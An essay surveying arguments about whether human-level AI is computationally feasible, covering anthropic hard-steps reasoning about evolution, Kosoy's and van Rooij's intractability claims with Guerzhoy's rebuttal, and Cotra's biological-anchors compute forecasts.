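The physicist Brandon Carter developed this line of reasoning. He warned in *The anthropic principle and its implications for biological evolution* (1983) that biologists can misread the evolutionary record if they ignore the conditions that made their existence possible. As Shulman and Bostrom present his argument, nothing in biology suggests that the typical time for intelligence to evolve should be close to the time a planet stays habitable. It could be far shorter or far longer. If it were far shorter, most civilisations would arise early in their planet's life, but ours took over four billion years. So it is probably far longer, in which case most planets never produce intelligence.

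The same reasoning limits how many lucky steps there could have been. Call a step hard if its average waiting time, A, is much longer than the planet's habitable period. Its chance of happening within a time t is then roughly t/A. For n such steps that must happen in order, the chance is roughly

tⁿ / (n! × A₁ × A₂ × … × Aₙ)

The waiting times affect how many planets succeed, but they have almost no effect on when each step happens on the planets that do. The timing of a step on a successful planet therefore doesn't show whether the step was hard or nearly impossible. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate this with an example from the economist Robin Hanson, in which people have an hour to pick five locks by trial and error. Even if one lock takes a million years to pick on average, the few people who open all five within the hour will typically have spent about 15 minutes on it.

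We can roughly estimate the number of hard steps from how much longer the Earth will stay habitable, because this remaining time tends to be about as long as the wait for each step. If the Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years and 1.1 billion remain, we would expect about four hard steps. With n hard steps, the share of successful planets that finish at least as early as the Earth is 0.8ⁿ. This is 21% for seven steps, the figure Hanson obtained, but only about two in ten billion for 100 steps. Unavoidable delays, such as waiting for oxygen to accumulate in the atmosphere, make the limit on the number of steps stricter. Luck could therefore have helped our ancestors past a few enormous obstacles, but it can't have sped up evolution all along.

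Shulman and Bostrom also infer that at most one hard step has happened in the six million years since the last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees. *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* suggests that there were none, because the change from apes to humans was so quick. But a hard step can itself happen quickly. The model predicts a long wait before the step, and that wait could have begun long before there were apes.

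### An easy module and a hard one

Kosoy's account needs one hard step, and she thinks the most intuitive place for it is between chimpanzees and humans. To explain why so much changed so recently, she divides intelligence into two modules. Natural selection can improve the easy module, E, but the hard module, H, which contains most of the Levin complexity, appeared by luck.

In this scenario, our ancestors first had an early version of E that worked with a crude substitute for H, which was good enough for a narrow range of tasks. When H appeared, natural selection quickly adapted E to it, turning a chimpanzee-like animal into modern humans.

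Kosoy notices a possible problem. If H was useful only to animals with some other trait, that trait should have existed long before H appeared. The best candidate she can think of is hands, which she dates to 100 million years ago, and she expects trees to disappear from the Earth in 600 million years. If H was equally likely to appear at any time between those dates, the chance of its appearing within the first 100 million years was one in seven, which is not a remarkable coincidence. But if H also needed a brain like that of the ancestor we share with chimpanzees, it appeared within the first six million of about 606 million years, and the chance of that was only 1%. The scenario is much more plausible if H could have been useful to much earlier animals, but Kosoy doesn't describe what H does in enough detail to tell whether it could.

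### Clever animals on other branches

Observers will always find that intelligence evolved at least once on their planet, but it need not have evolved in other lineages there. Shulman and Bostrom therefore give weight to traits that evolved more than once. Octopuses have memory, signal to one another visually and use tools. Their last common ancestor with humans, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Crows, whose ancestors split from ours about 300 million years ago, also make tools. A crow named Betty bent a wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. The elephant lineage split from ours about 100 million years ago.

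This is good evidence that getting from a primitive nervous system to a crow's abilities didn't take extraordinary luck. In a set of slides, Shulman lists three remaining explanations. Human-level intelligence may be fairly easy to evolve from there. There may be a hard step between animals like chimpanzees or crows and humans. Or the lucky step may have been the evolution, in the common ancestor, of a brain design that was unusually easy to extend.

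The last possibility is hard to exclude because all these animals inherited their neurons from a common ancestor. Eyes, similarly, evolved many times with very different anatomy, yet all use opsins, a family of proteins that the common ancestor already had. It's also possible that crow intelligence is a dead end, just as a chess program's methods are a dead end for most other tasks.

No second species has reached human-level intelligence, but Shulman and Bostrom think this may be only weak evidence that such intelligence is hard to evolve, because the first species to get there tends to take over the role and drive its rivals extinct, as humans may have done to other hominids. The evidence counts against a long series of lucky steps and against great difficulty in getting from worm-level to crow-level intelligence. It still allows for a single lucky step beyond the crow level, and Kosoy's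 argument requires only one.

### Correcting the evolution estimate for luck

If evolution was lucky, reliably producing intelligence would take more computation than the estimated 10⁴¹ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt list a correction, which they credit to Ege Erdil, that would raise the estimate by up to six orders of magnitude, to 10⁴⁷ FLOP.

The obvious correction is far larger. If only one planet in 10²⁰ succeeds, repeating evolution on 10²⁰ planets would multiply the computation by 10²⁰. But a discussion in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor* points out that it would be much cheaper to let evolution run for longer on one planet. With n hard steps, the chance of success grows with tⁿ, so making success likely takes a run longer by a factor of about

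10^(20/n)

One hard step requires the full 20 orders of magnitude, two steps require ten, and ten steps require two. Six orders of magnitude would correspond to between three and four hard steps, which is close to the number suggested by the Earth's remaining habitable time.

The figure of 10²⁰ comes from Hanson's model of civilisations that spread through space. In that model, their origins are about a billion light years apart, and a cube that wide contains around 10²⁰ planets. The chance of success per planet could be far lower if the universe is infinite and most civilisations are too far apart to ever meet.

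The formula also works only if the steps are about equally hard. If one step accounts for nearly all the difficulty, the run must be almost 10²⁰ times longer however many other steps there are, and nobody can tell from the timing of evolution whether this is so. But the hard steps may have been the origin of life or of complex cells, which an engineer building an AI can skip, and then the estimate for nervous systems needs no correction. Six orders of magnitude is a reasonable guess under one set of assumptions, but it isn't an upper limit.

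### Objections to Kosoy and her answers

One of several objections in the comments under Kosoy's post was that a problem whose difficulty grows exponentially may still be easy at the size that matters, as with the 40-switch lock. Kosoy agreed entirely. She said that AGI design could be exponentially hard in general while human-level intelligence remained feasible, and that settling the question would take much more than her "handwaving".

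Another objection was that complexity theory mostly concerns worst cases. Nobody has a fast method that always finds the shortest route through hundreds of cities, but simple rules of thumb find routes good enough for everyday use. Kosoy replied that there is also a theory of problems that are hard on average, and that its limits apply to rules of thumb as much as to any other method. Her critic answered that this theory is less developed, and that nobody knows what the average problem for an intelligent system looks like. Without knowing that, we can't use the theory to show that building an AGI is one of the hard cases.

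A commenter also suggested that a short program could search for an AGI and then become it, however rare AGIs are. Kosoy answered that her measure of intelligence takes computing time into account, so a program that has to finish a hopelessly long search before doing anything useful would score badly. This is a good answer, but it doesn't show that every intelligent program needs such a search. A mathematician commenting under Häggström's post argued for nearly the opposite view. He said that anyone can in principle follow any mathematical proof, however advanced, which suggested to him that a fairly short program could provide the core of reasoning and that other abilities could be added to it.

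One objection was that if getting from worms to chimpanzees was easy and getting from chimpanzees to humans was hard, machines should have matched chimpanzees first. In 2015, however, machines could beat people at chess and plan deliveries for large companies, but they couldn't recognise objects in a jungle or move through it as a chimpanzee can. Kosoy replied that she was more confident that a hard step exists than that it lies between chimpanzees and humans. She placed it somewhere beyond the AI software of the day, which she argued succeeded at narrow tasks but failed at those that need creativity, such as proving theorems or devising theories of physics.

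### Copying a brain instead of searching for one

Kosoy concluded that if designing an AGI from scratch is intractable, people will have to use the solution that already exists. They could work out how the brain functions and improve module E in living people, or copy H into a computer and write a new E for it. Either way, they would have to keep the H that evolution found. She expected this to take a government project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and worried that an authoritarian state would succeed first.

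Copying a brain avoids the search but still takes work. In his review, Husfeldt quotes Bostrom's remark that once researchers can emulate a tiny brain, the rest is a matter of scaling, and objects that scaling is the whole problem. Häggström replies that the work should grow roughly in proportion to the brain's size, or somewhat faster, but not exponentially.

In the comments, Husfeldt, or someone writing as him, accepted that emulation need not take exponential time. He supposed that every neuron might affect every other, which for a billion neurons gives 10¹⁸ operations per update. At 100 updates a second, that would take 100 billion ordinary computers. Another commenter pointed out that a neuron has only about 1,000 connections. Even with ten billion neurons, that is 10¹³ operations per update, or 10¹⁵ a second, which matches Carlsmith's estimate. The harder part may be measuring the connections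 and their strengths in a real brain, but if someone can do that, emulation doesn't require searching for an intelligent program.

### Both arguments in late 2026

Nobody found the systems built since 2015 by exhaustive search, so they don't affect Husfeldt's claim about that method, but they do bear on his claim that nobody knows how to follow a path to greater intelligence. Gradient descent follows one, and has produced models that write working programs, learn unfamiliar games from experience and settle open mathematical problems. This may not be the path evolution took, but Husfeldt's argument requires that people have no usable path at all. His judgement that machine learning was an unlikely route now looks mistaken. He could still be right that no known path leads all the way to superintelligence, since progress from gradient descent may level off.

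The evidence also counts against Kosoy's examples of what machines couldn't do. GPT-6 Astra's disproof of a conjecture that Erdős posed in 1931 is the kind of creative mathematics she had in mind. If there is a hard step, it must lie beyond what today's models can do, which leaves less room for one than there was in 2015.

Her claim about Levin complexity is harder to test this way. In the bound of 2^(Kt − l) steps, l includes all the information given to the design process, which for a language model includes an enormous amount of human writing. Even a billion bits of text would reduce the bound to one step for a program with a Kt of a billion. An intelligent program could therefore have a very high Kt and still be quick to produce by training.

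A defender of Kosoy could also say that training on human writing copies part of H from what human brains have produced. Her conclusion would then be half right, because engineers relied on the solution evolution had found but didn't need to understand or scan a brain to do it. A system that became generally capable without any human data would be much stronger evidence against her. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but it learned only to play Go.

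None of this shows whether evolution was lucky to produce intelligence. Natural selection doesn't compute gradients, so a problem can be manageable for gradient descent and nearly impossible for evolution. Octopus intelligence and the age of the Earth are still better evidence about whether evolution was lucky than any AI model.

Soon after Kosoy published her argument, a commenter referred her to Shulman and Bostrom's paper, and she added a note calling her treatment of selection effects "unforgivably oversimplified". She promised a better analysis and expected it to support her conclusion that people would reach superintelligence by way of the human brain. Husfeldt doesn't seem to have published a revision of his argument. In *Why we need to curb the reckless race toward superintelligence* (2026), Häggström calls AI development the greatest single risk factor for the rest of the decade.

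## The claimed proof that learning human-like behaviour is intractable

Kosoy only drew an analogy between designing an AGI and solving NP-complete problems, but van Rooij and colleagues claim to have proved a theorem. They argue in *Computational Brain & Behavior* (September 2024) that no feasible method can produce human-like intelligence by learning from examples of human behaviour. If they are right, no realistic search budget is large enough, even with a cleverer way of searching.

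### An engineer with perfect data

The paper describes an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants a program that behaves like a person. Ingenia works from error-free examples, each pairing a situation with something a person did in it, and can freely use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The paper also assumes that human thought is a kind of computation, so at least one program that behaves like a person exists, and Ingenia only has to find it or one that comes close.

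Van Rooij and colleagues call this task AI-by-Learning. Each situation, s, is a string of n bits, and the examples come from a distribution, D, which determines how often each pairing of situation and behaviour occurs. Given these examples and a limit of K bits on the program's length, Ingenia has to find a program A within that limit for which

probability that A's behaviour in s belongs to Bₛ ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε

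Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ contains the ones a person might show in situation s. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the success rate of picking behaviours at random, and ε is the margin by which the program must beat it. Ingenia's method need only succeed with probability at least δ. Both ε and δ can be small but must be non-negligible, meaning that as n grows they shrink no faster than 1/nᵈ for some fixed d.

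Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and ten of them are human-like in each situation, so a random choice is right 1% of the time. If situations are 1,000 bits long and d is 1, the method has to produce a program that is right 1.1% of the time, and has to succeed in only one of every thousand attempts. Van Rooij and colleagues made the requirement this weak on purpose, reasoning that if even such a poor imitation is infeasible, a good one must be too.

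### NP-hard problems and reductions

Computer scientists usually call a problem tractable if some method solves every case in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the case's size, n. When n is 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

Many problems have answers that are easy to check but seem hard to find. One example is the satisfiability problem, or SAT. Given a panel of switches and a list of conditions, such as "switch 3 is up, or switch 7 is down, or switch 12 is up", the problem is to decide whether any setting of the switches meets all the conditions. Anyone can check a proposed setting by reading down the list, but no known method can always find a working setting, or show that none exists, in polynomial time.

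NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proof of a "yes" in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for solving it would give us one for every problem in NP. SAT is NP-complete because it is NP-hard and also in NP. Most researchers believe that no polynomial-time method exists for NP-complete problems. This is the conjecture that P ≠ NP, where P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time.

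To prove that a new problem is hard, researchers use a reduction, which turns a method for one problem into a method for another. For example, anyone who can sort a list of numbers can find the median by reading off the middle entry of the sorted list. So if someone proved that finding the median takes a very long time, sorting would have to take a very long time too. The proof has to start with a problem already known to be hard and show that a fast method for the new problem would give a fast method for the old one.

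### How the Ingenia theorem works

Van Rooij and colleagues start from a hard problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver receives n-bit strings, each labelled yes or no, and a number k. It must decide which of two cases holds, and is promised that one of them does. In the perfect case, some efficient program of at most k bits labels every string correctly. In the chance case, no program of at most k bits does noticeably better than tossing a coin.

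The two cases can be hard to tell apart, even though they are as different as they could be. In the perfect case, the labels can look like coin tosses to anyone who hasn't found the program, just as a well-encrypted message looks random to anyone without the key. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that Perfect-vs-Chance is NP-hard.

Suppose Ingenia has a fast method, M, for AI-by-Learning. To apply it to Perfect-vs-Chance, we treat the strings as situations and the labels as behaviours, and set the length limit K equal to k. We run M several times, test each resulting program on new examples, and keep the most accurate one. If it clearly beats a coin toss, we answer "perfect". Otherwise, we answer "chance".

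This gives the right answer with high probability. In the perfect case, a good program exists, so M must sometimes find one that beats chance. In the chance case, no program within the limit beats chance, so M can't find one. For example, if M produces a program with 51% accuracy once in every hundred runs, 500 runs have a 99% chance of producing at least one. Testing each program on 250,000 new examples is then enough to tell 51% from 50%, even though some of the 500 programs may score above 50% by luck.

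A fast M would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and so every problem in NP, quickly. If no method can do that, a fast M can't exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia theorem. They allow the programs to be quick to run, so the difficulty lies entirely in finding them.

The theorem assumes that the standard conjecture also holds for randomised methods, because M and the tests can involve chance. Most researchers believe this too. The proof also needs the length limit, because if K were much larger than k, M might return a long program that beats a coin toss even in the chance case, and the test would give the wrong answer. The proof therefore doesn't cover a learner with far more memory than the shortest good program needs, although encryption suggests that some distributions would be too hard for that learner as well.

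The dispute arose from an assumption about D. The reduction gives M whatever distribution Perfect-vs-Chance supplies, so M has to work on every distribution that a computer can sample in polynomial time.

### Why more data and computation would not help

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that AI resembling a human mind is "astronomically unlikely" within the next few decades. They call existing systems "decoys", which look human-like only until someone tests them rigorously. In the Belgian technology magazine Computable, van Rooij went further, calling human-level AGI impossible and predicting there would never be enough computing power to create it with machine learning. The paper says that human-level AGI is possible in principle but infeasible in practice.

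On this view, more computation would help only a little. If the work doubled with every bit added to the situations, as it does with every switch added to a blind lock, a much faster computer could handle only slightly longer situations. More memory raises K, but Ingenia then faces a larger case of the same problem.

More examples wouldn't help much because the hard cases already have enough. In the perfect case of Perfect-vs-Chance, about 7,000 examples would almost certainly rule out every program of up to 1,000 bits that is wrong more than a tenth of the time. But finding a program that fits the examples could still be infeasible, as with guess and check.

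Van Rooij and colleagues also reject the idea of building a mind in parts. If engineers could feasibly train separate systems for language, perception and reasoning and then combine them, they would have a feasible way to build the whole mind, which the theorem rules out. So either some of the parts are intractable or combining them is. The researchers argue that abilities such as language are intractable on their own because people can use them in an unlimited range of situations.

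The paper's claim that every existing AI fails to meet even the theorem's low standard is harder to accept. Suppose someone types a question and the behaviour is a reply of 100 characters. At seven bits per character there are 2⁷⁰⁰ possible replies, nearly all of them gibberish, so the chance of picking a sensible one at random is practically zero. If even one in ten of a chatbot's replies is something a person might have typed, the chatbot beats chance by ten percentage points.

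Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that performance will collapse as situations become more complex. But the theorem is about how difficulty grows as n increases without limit, so we can't use it to determine whether a particular system fails at a particular n.

### Guerzhoy's reply

Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof uses the letter D for two different things. D is the distribution of situations and human behaviours in the description of Ingenia's task, but an arbitrary distribution in the reduction.

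This difference breaks the argument. A method might learn well from examples of human behaviour and fail completely on encrypted data. Such a method couldn't be used to solve Perfect-vs-Chance, so its existence wouldn't contradict Hirahara's result. The reduction works only if Ingenia's method can learn from any distribution, and Guerzhoy points out that the paper's appendix does require a method that works "regardless of the distribution". But with that requirement, the theorem shows only that no feasible method can learn everything that is easy to compute. Researchers have accepted this since Leslie Valiant's 1984 work on the theory of learning, and it isn't specific to human behaviour.

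Guerzhoy replaces "AGI" in the proof with "image recognition in ImageNet", a collection of labelled photographs. The mathematics stays the same because the proof uses no facts about human behaviour. The proof would therefore also show that learning to classify these photographs is intractable, yet neural networks have done it since 2012.

Guerzhoy's second example is learning to tell whether an image's average brightness is above or below the middle of the scale. This task stays easy however large the image gets, but the same substitution would "prove" it intractable. The example therefore avoids the possible objection that the photographs have a limited size, while the theorem concerns situations that keep getting longer.

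His comparison with SAT makes the same point about hard problems in general. If every condition on the list mentions only two switches, the problem becomes easy. A condition such as "switch 3 is up or switch 7 is down" means that if switch 3 is down, switch 7 must be down, so a computer can quickly follow these consequences and check whether they ever conflict. Such lists are still cases of SAT, and they are easy even though SAT in general is NP-hard. Likewise, learning human-like behaviour is one case of the general learning problem, and the theorem doesn't show whether that case is hard.

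This also undermines the claim that the theorem gives a lower bound on the difficulty of building human-like AI. Ingenia's task is easier than a real engineer's because the data are perfect and the standard is low, but having to learn from any distribution makes it harder, possibly by far more.

Van Rooij and colleagues don't seem to have published a direct answer. According to Guerzhoy, their paper and a social media post by van Rooij both suggest that it matters that D isn't completely arbitrary, because a computer must be able to draw examples from it in polynomial time. He replies that this condition excludes too little. A fast program can produce strings that no person would write, or use a cryptographic function to choose its behaviour, and nobody has shown that human behaviour is like that.

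Van Rooij and Guest have continued to cite the theorem in later writing for psychologists, though some of their arguments there are about explanation rather than prediction. A news item from Radboud University about their views compares AI models to tide tables, which people used to predict the tides long before anyone could explain them. The comparison is a reasonable warning against treating an AI model as a theory of the mind. But it doesn't support the theorem, because the theorem is about prediction and tide tables predict the tides very well.

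### What structure in human behaviour could do

Guerzhoy gives several examples of such structure. People playing chess nearly always make legal moves, which rules out most of what a program could do. Natural images have a hierarchical structure that suits convolutional networks, which detect the same small patterns everywhere in an image. A learning method whose built-in assumptions, called its inductive bias, suit the data can learn quickly where a blind search would fail.

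Children also provide evidence that human behaviour has structure a learner can use. They come to behave like the people around them after a limited number of examples. If thought is a computation, as the paper grants, so is a child's learning. Ingenia can use any possible method, so the method children use should be available to Ingenia too. The comparison isn't exact, because children also act, ask questions and receive corrections, which gives them better information than randomly drawn examples. Still, it suggests that human behaviour is learnable with the right starting point, which in the child's case came from evolution.

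None of this proves that engineers will find a suitable starting point. Guerzhoy accepts that they may never find one and agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable. Language models are evidence that current methods have useful biases for much of what people write, but those biases may not be enough for everything people do.

### Branwen's objections to arguments from complexity

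The writer Gwern Branwen makes a broader case against this kind of argument in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. The essay responds to writers such as Ramez Naam, who argued that a more intelligent machine would soon run into problems whose difficulty grows too steeply for extra intelligence to help much. Branwen lists several ways around such difficulties, and these workarounds differ greatly in how they affect the Ingenia theorem.

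The most familiar way around NP-hardness is to accept an approximate answer. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities is NP-hard, but researchers have found a route through 1,904,711 cities that is at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible. Approximation doesn't help against the Ingenia theorem, because AI-by-Learning already requires only a program that barely beats chance. Randomness doesn't help either, because the theorem covers randomised methods.

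Branwen's point about average cases does affect the theorem. The problems people care about are often much easier than the worst ones that fit the definition. Branwen cites a planning program that took 14.5 seconds to solve a SAT problem with 20 million switches, taken from a standard set of test problems about satellites. A problem of that size has far too many possible settings to check one by one.

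This objection applies to the Ingenia theorem even though the theorem measures a program's average success over all situations, because it takes that average within whichever distribution is worst for the learner. Silva's bounds on score-only search are also worst-case results, so we can infer little from either about a particular target unless we know that it is one of the hard ones.

A closely related approach is to specialise. Any method that sorts a list by comparing entries needs on the order of n log n comparisons, but a method designed only for whole numbers in a known range, such as exam marks, can be faster. That method doesn't have to sort names, and a learner designed for human behaviour similarly doesn't have to cope with encrypted data. This is a more general form of Guerzhoy's point about inductive bias.

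Constants don't affect the theorem, but they affect its practical consequences. A method that takes 1.0001ⁿ steps counts as intractable, but it needs only about 22,000 steps for a case of 100,000 bits, though more than 10⁴³ for a million bits. A method that takes n²⁰ steps counts as tractable, but for 100,000 bits it needs 10¹⁰⁰ steps, more than Bremermann's limit for a computer the size of the Earth. To compare AI-by-Learning with a search budget, we would need the number of steps required for situations of realistic length, which the theorem doesn't provide.

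Branwen also suggests changing the problem. For example, a warehouse robot that sees poorly can follow lines painted on the floor. Similarly, a system can be useful, and perhaps generally intelligent, without choosing the behaviours a person would choose. AlphaGo Zero learned Go without imitating people, and a system that searches for mathematical proofs can learn from a program that checks them. The Ingenia theorem concerns only learning to imitate people from examples, so even a valid version wouldn't rule out engineers building intelligence by other means. These alternatives matter less to cognitive scientists, who want to understand the human mind in particular.

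The essay also quotes Aaronson's observation that P ≠ NP, if true, plausibly limits human brains as much as computers. Machines could outperform people without solving NP-hard problems in general, because they only need better rules of thumb than ours. Branwen adds that small advantages can accumulate and that software is easy to copy. These are replies to Naam's claim that more intelligent machines would make little difference, and they don't bear on whether a machine can learn to behave like a person.

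### What a valid proof would have to show

A valid proof would need a mathematical definition of human behaviour. Van Rooij and colleagues describe D in words as what people might do in different situations, but Guerzhoy notes that a reduction can't use a property that nobody has stated precisely. The definition would also have to cover situations of any length. People live for a limited time and take in limited information, so it would have to specify what counts as human behaviour in situations too long for anyone to experience.

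The proof would then have to show that the hard problem occurs within that behaviour. One could argue that people can carry out any algorithm, including ones whose results look random to an observer. Guerzhoy doubts that they can do so in their heads, because human working memory is small. With pen and paper they can do more, but then the intermediate steps may appear in the data. A record of every line of a long multiplication is much easier to learn from than a list of final answers.

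Leaving those steps out could make the task impossible for reasons unrelated to how hard human intelligence is to learn. For example, a one-time pad encrypts a message by combining it with a random key that is as long as the message and never reused. No learner, however intelligent, can predict the encrypted messages without seeing the keys. People may also only carry out algorithms that somebody has already written down, or close variations on them. If so, including code for those algorithms in the training data could make them much easier to learn.

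The proof would also have to show that hard cases make up nearly all of human behaviour, or restrict its claim to a smaller set of behaviours and explain why that set matters. AI-by-Learning measures success across all situations, so if people behaved unpredictably in one situation in a hundred, a program that succeeded in the other 99 would still easily pass.

Finally, the proof would have to deal with what a learner can know in advance. If there is only one distribution, a method that ignores the examples and prints the right program solves the problem immediately. Nobody knows how to write that method, but the paper grants that the program exists and lets Ingenia use any method at all, so it can't rule out a fast method for human behaviour alone. A meaningful result would have to consider a large family of ways people might have behaved, and show that neither biology, psychology nor the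 structure of existing networks narrows that family enough to make learning feasible.

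## How search budgets are used in forecasts

Forecasters turn a search budget into a date by estimating how much computation advanced AI requires and when somebody will be able to afford it. Cotra's 2020 report is the best-known example. In a 2023 survey cited by Ahuja and Schmidt, it was the second most common basis for respondents' beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive, after their own reasoning. Cotra defines transformative AI as a model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

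### From a budget to a date

The forecast date is the first year in which

dollars × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain ≥ FLOP required with 2020 methods

The dollars are the amount a developer will spend on a single training run. The algorithmic gain is how much more each FLOP achieves than it did in 2020 because of better training methods. Forecasters call the product on the left effective compute.

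Cotra's best guess for 2025 was a billion-dollar run at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, or 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is close to the roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used for Grok 4, which was released that year. In Epoch AI's summary of her assumptions, spending then doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's output, and the price of compute halves every 2.5 years until it has fallen about a millionfold. While both trends last, the largest affordable run grows 1.9-fold a year.

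Suppose the training requires 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP with 2020 methods, and better algorithms halve that every two years until it has fallen a thousandfold, to 3 × 10³¹ FLOP in 2040. The largest affordable run reaches that amount around 2043 and costs about $500 billion. Spending would be near its limit by then, so if the requirement were ten times larger, most of the extra compute would have to come from cheaper hardware, and the date would be about eight years later. An error in a growth rate can shift the date more, because it compounds every year.

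### Cotra's anchors and their weights

Estimating the requirement is the difficult part. Cotra takes six estimates from biology, which she calls anchors, and gives each a probability of being about right.

The lifetime anchor starts from the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. Carlsmith's estimate for the brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and 32 years is about 10⁹ seconds, so the total is 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra doubts that training can be as efficient as childhood. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, trained on text that would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read, and AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II, needed 10,000 lifetimes of experience. Babies may also start with useful knowledge from evolution, such as a sense of what faces look like. She therefore multiplies the total by about a thousand, a factor she calls somewhat arbitrary.

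Her three neural-network anchors assume a model that runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times the brain's rate, and has about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. The anchors differ in their effective horizon, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model has helped. According to a comment on her *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), the median data requirement in her report is 22 trillion stretches of experience. If each lasts 30 seconds, training takes 10¹⁶ × 30 × 2.2 × 10¹³, or about 7 × 10³⁰ FLOP. Making the horizon a thousand times longer multiplies the compute required by a thousand.

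Under the genome anchor, the model runs at the same speed but has only about 750 million parameters, one for each byte in the human genome. A model with fewer parameters needs less training data, but each parameter would have to take part in millions of operations at every step, far more than in any ordinary network. Cotra doubts that researchers could quickly design such a model. She finds the anchor more plausible as an estimate of how much of an ordinary network's training has to involve long horizons.

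| Anchor | Median requirement with 2020 methods | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ FLOP | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon up to 17 minutes | 10³¹ FLOP | 20% |
| Neural network, horizon up to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon up to 32 years | 10³⁸ FLOP | 15% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ FLOP | 10% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ FLOP | 10% |
| More than any anchor predicts | not estimated | 10% |

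Cotra gives the lifetime anchor the lowest weight, partly because if 10²⁴ FLOP were enough, a company could have built a world-changing system in 2020 for about $10 million, and none had. For the same reason, Cotra sets the probability to zero below AlphaStar's 10²³ FLOP and reduces it for budgets up to 10²⁷ FLOP. This removes about 30% of the lifetime anchor's probability and raises its median to about 10²⁸ FLOP.

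Cotra combined the anchors with her projections of affordable compute and got a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and 78% by 2100. She rounded the median to 2050. In the calculation, she assumed that if even evolution's budget is too small, nobody will build transformative AI this century.

### When evolution's budget becomes affordable

The evolution anchor matters more than its 10% weight suggests because it also serves as an upper bound on the compute needed. Cotra thinks there is about a 90% chance that 10⁴¹ FLOP or less would be enough. She could accept an estimate of 75%, but doesn't see how anyone could defend 50% or less.

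From Grok 4's 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the ceiling is a factor of 2 × 10¹⁴ away. At Epoch AI's growth rate of five times a year, covering that distance takes

log(2 × 10¹⁴) / log 5 ≈ 20 years

The trend is very unlikely to last that long. If the price of compute halves every 2.5 years, cheaper hardware provides a factor of about 300 over the period, and the rest has to come from higher spending. The cost of a run would have to rise from a billion dollars to 7 × 10²⁰ dollars, millions of times the world's annual output. Energy is also a problem, since even at the brain's efficiency, 10⁴¹ FLOP takes as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in about 500 years.

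Better algorithms could make up some of the difference. Estimates of how much they reduce the compute needed for a given result range from about three to 60 times a year. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 essay on Cotra's forecast, notes that the apparent speed varies by an order of magnitude depending on whether researchers measure it on an easy task or a hard one. Cotra also assumes a limit to the total gain, which for the evolution anchor is a factor of 100,000. If compute keeps growing fivefold a year, her limit matters more than the rate:

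| Algorithmic gain per year | Years to the ceiling, no limit on total gain | Years to the ceiling, total gain limited to 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 20 |
| 3 times | 12 | 13 |
| 60 times | 6 | 13 |

It's also doubtful that these rates apply to simulated evolution at all. Cotra's main source, a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown, found that the best image classifier of 2019 needed 44 times less compute than one from 2012 to reach the same accuracy. Such gains come from better network designs and better gradient-based training. They don't shorten a simulated worm's life or reduce the number of worms needed for a slightly better gene to spread. A programmer could get these gains by replacing mutation and selection with gradient descent, but that would be a different search, and evolution's success in nature wouldn't guarantee that it works.

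A simulation of evolution would also save compute in other ways, such as through smaller populations and less noisy tests of fitness. Hardly anyone is trying to evolve general intelligence from worms, so nobody has measured how fast those savings are growing.

### Are evolution and engineering comparable?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on the risks of advanced AI, rejects the whole method in an essay subtitled *The Trick That Never Works*. He argues that evolution, a brain and a designed system use computation so differently that knowing how much one of them needs helps very little in estimating how much the others need. He also expects new ideas to change what is possible, which a forecast can't represent by assuming a steady rate of algorithmic progress. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* compares this to aeroplanes, which nobody could build in 1900 at any price but many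 people could build by 1920.

One of his examples, in the excerpts collected as *Bio Anchors*, is AlphaGo, DeepMind's 2016 Go program. If better algorithms only halve the compute required every two to three years, a team using 2006 methods should have been able to match AlphaGo with eight to 16 times as much compute. But researchers in 2006 were only beginning to publish ways of training deep networks, so the task was probably beyond them even with far more compute than that.

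Holden Karnofsky, who then led the foundation where Cotra worked, answers in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of this criticism addresses assumptions the report doesn't make. He reads the anchors as bounds on when transformative AI is likely, and doesn't think developers will follow any of the paths they describe. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he calls the evolution anchor very conservative because machine learning progresses much faster than natural selection.

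Yudkowsky's objection is strong against a median date such as 2052, which requires the anchors to be roughly right, but weaker against the ceiling, which requires only that engineers can search at least as efficiently as evolution did. His AlphaGo example suggests that Cotra's dates were too late, because it implies that new methods save far more compute than she assumed. But the ceiling holds only if engineers can set up the search, and Karnofsky concedes that they might not manage this if nobody finds a way to give an AI enough attempts at the important tasks. Sempere also doubts that the evolution anchor is an upper bound, because it leaves out the animals' environments.

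### Who searches for the architecture?

Jennifer Lin objects that Cotra's total leaves out part of evolution's search. Natural selection changed how brains grow, which kinds of cells they contain and how they learn, whereas a training run adjusts the parameters of a design someone has already chosen. A simulation that varied all of these features would also have to compute what kind of nervous system each new genome produces.

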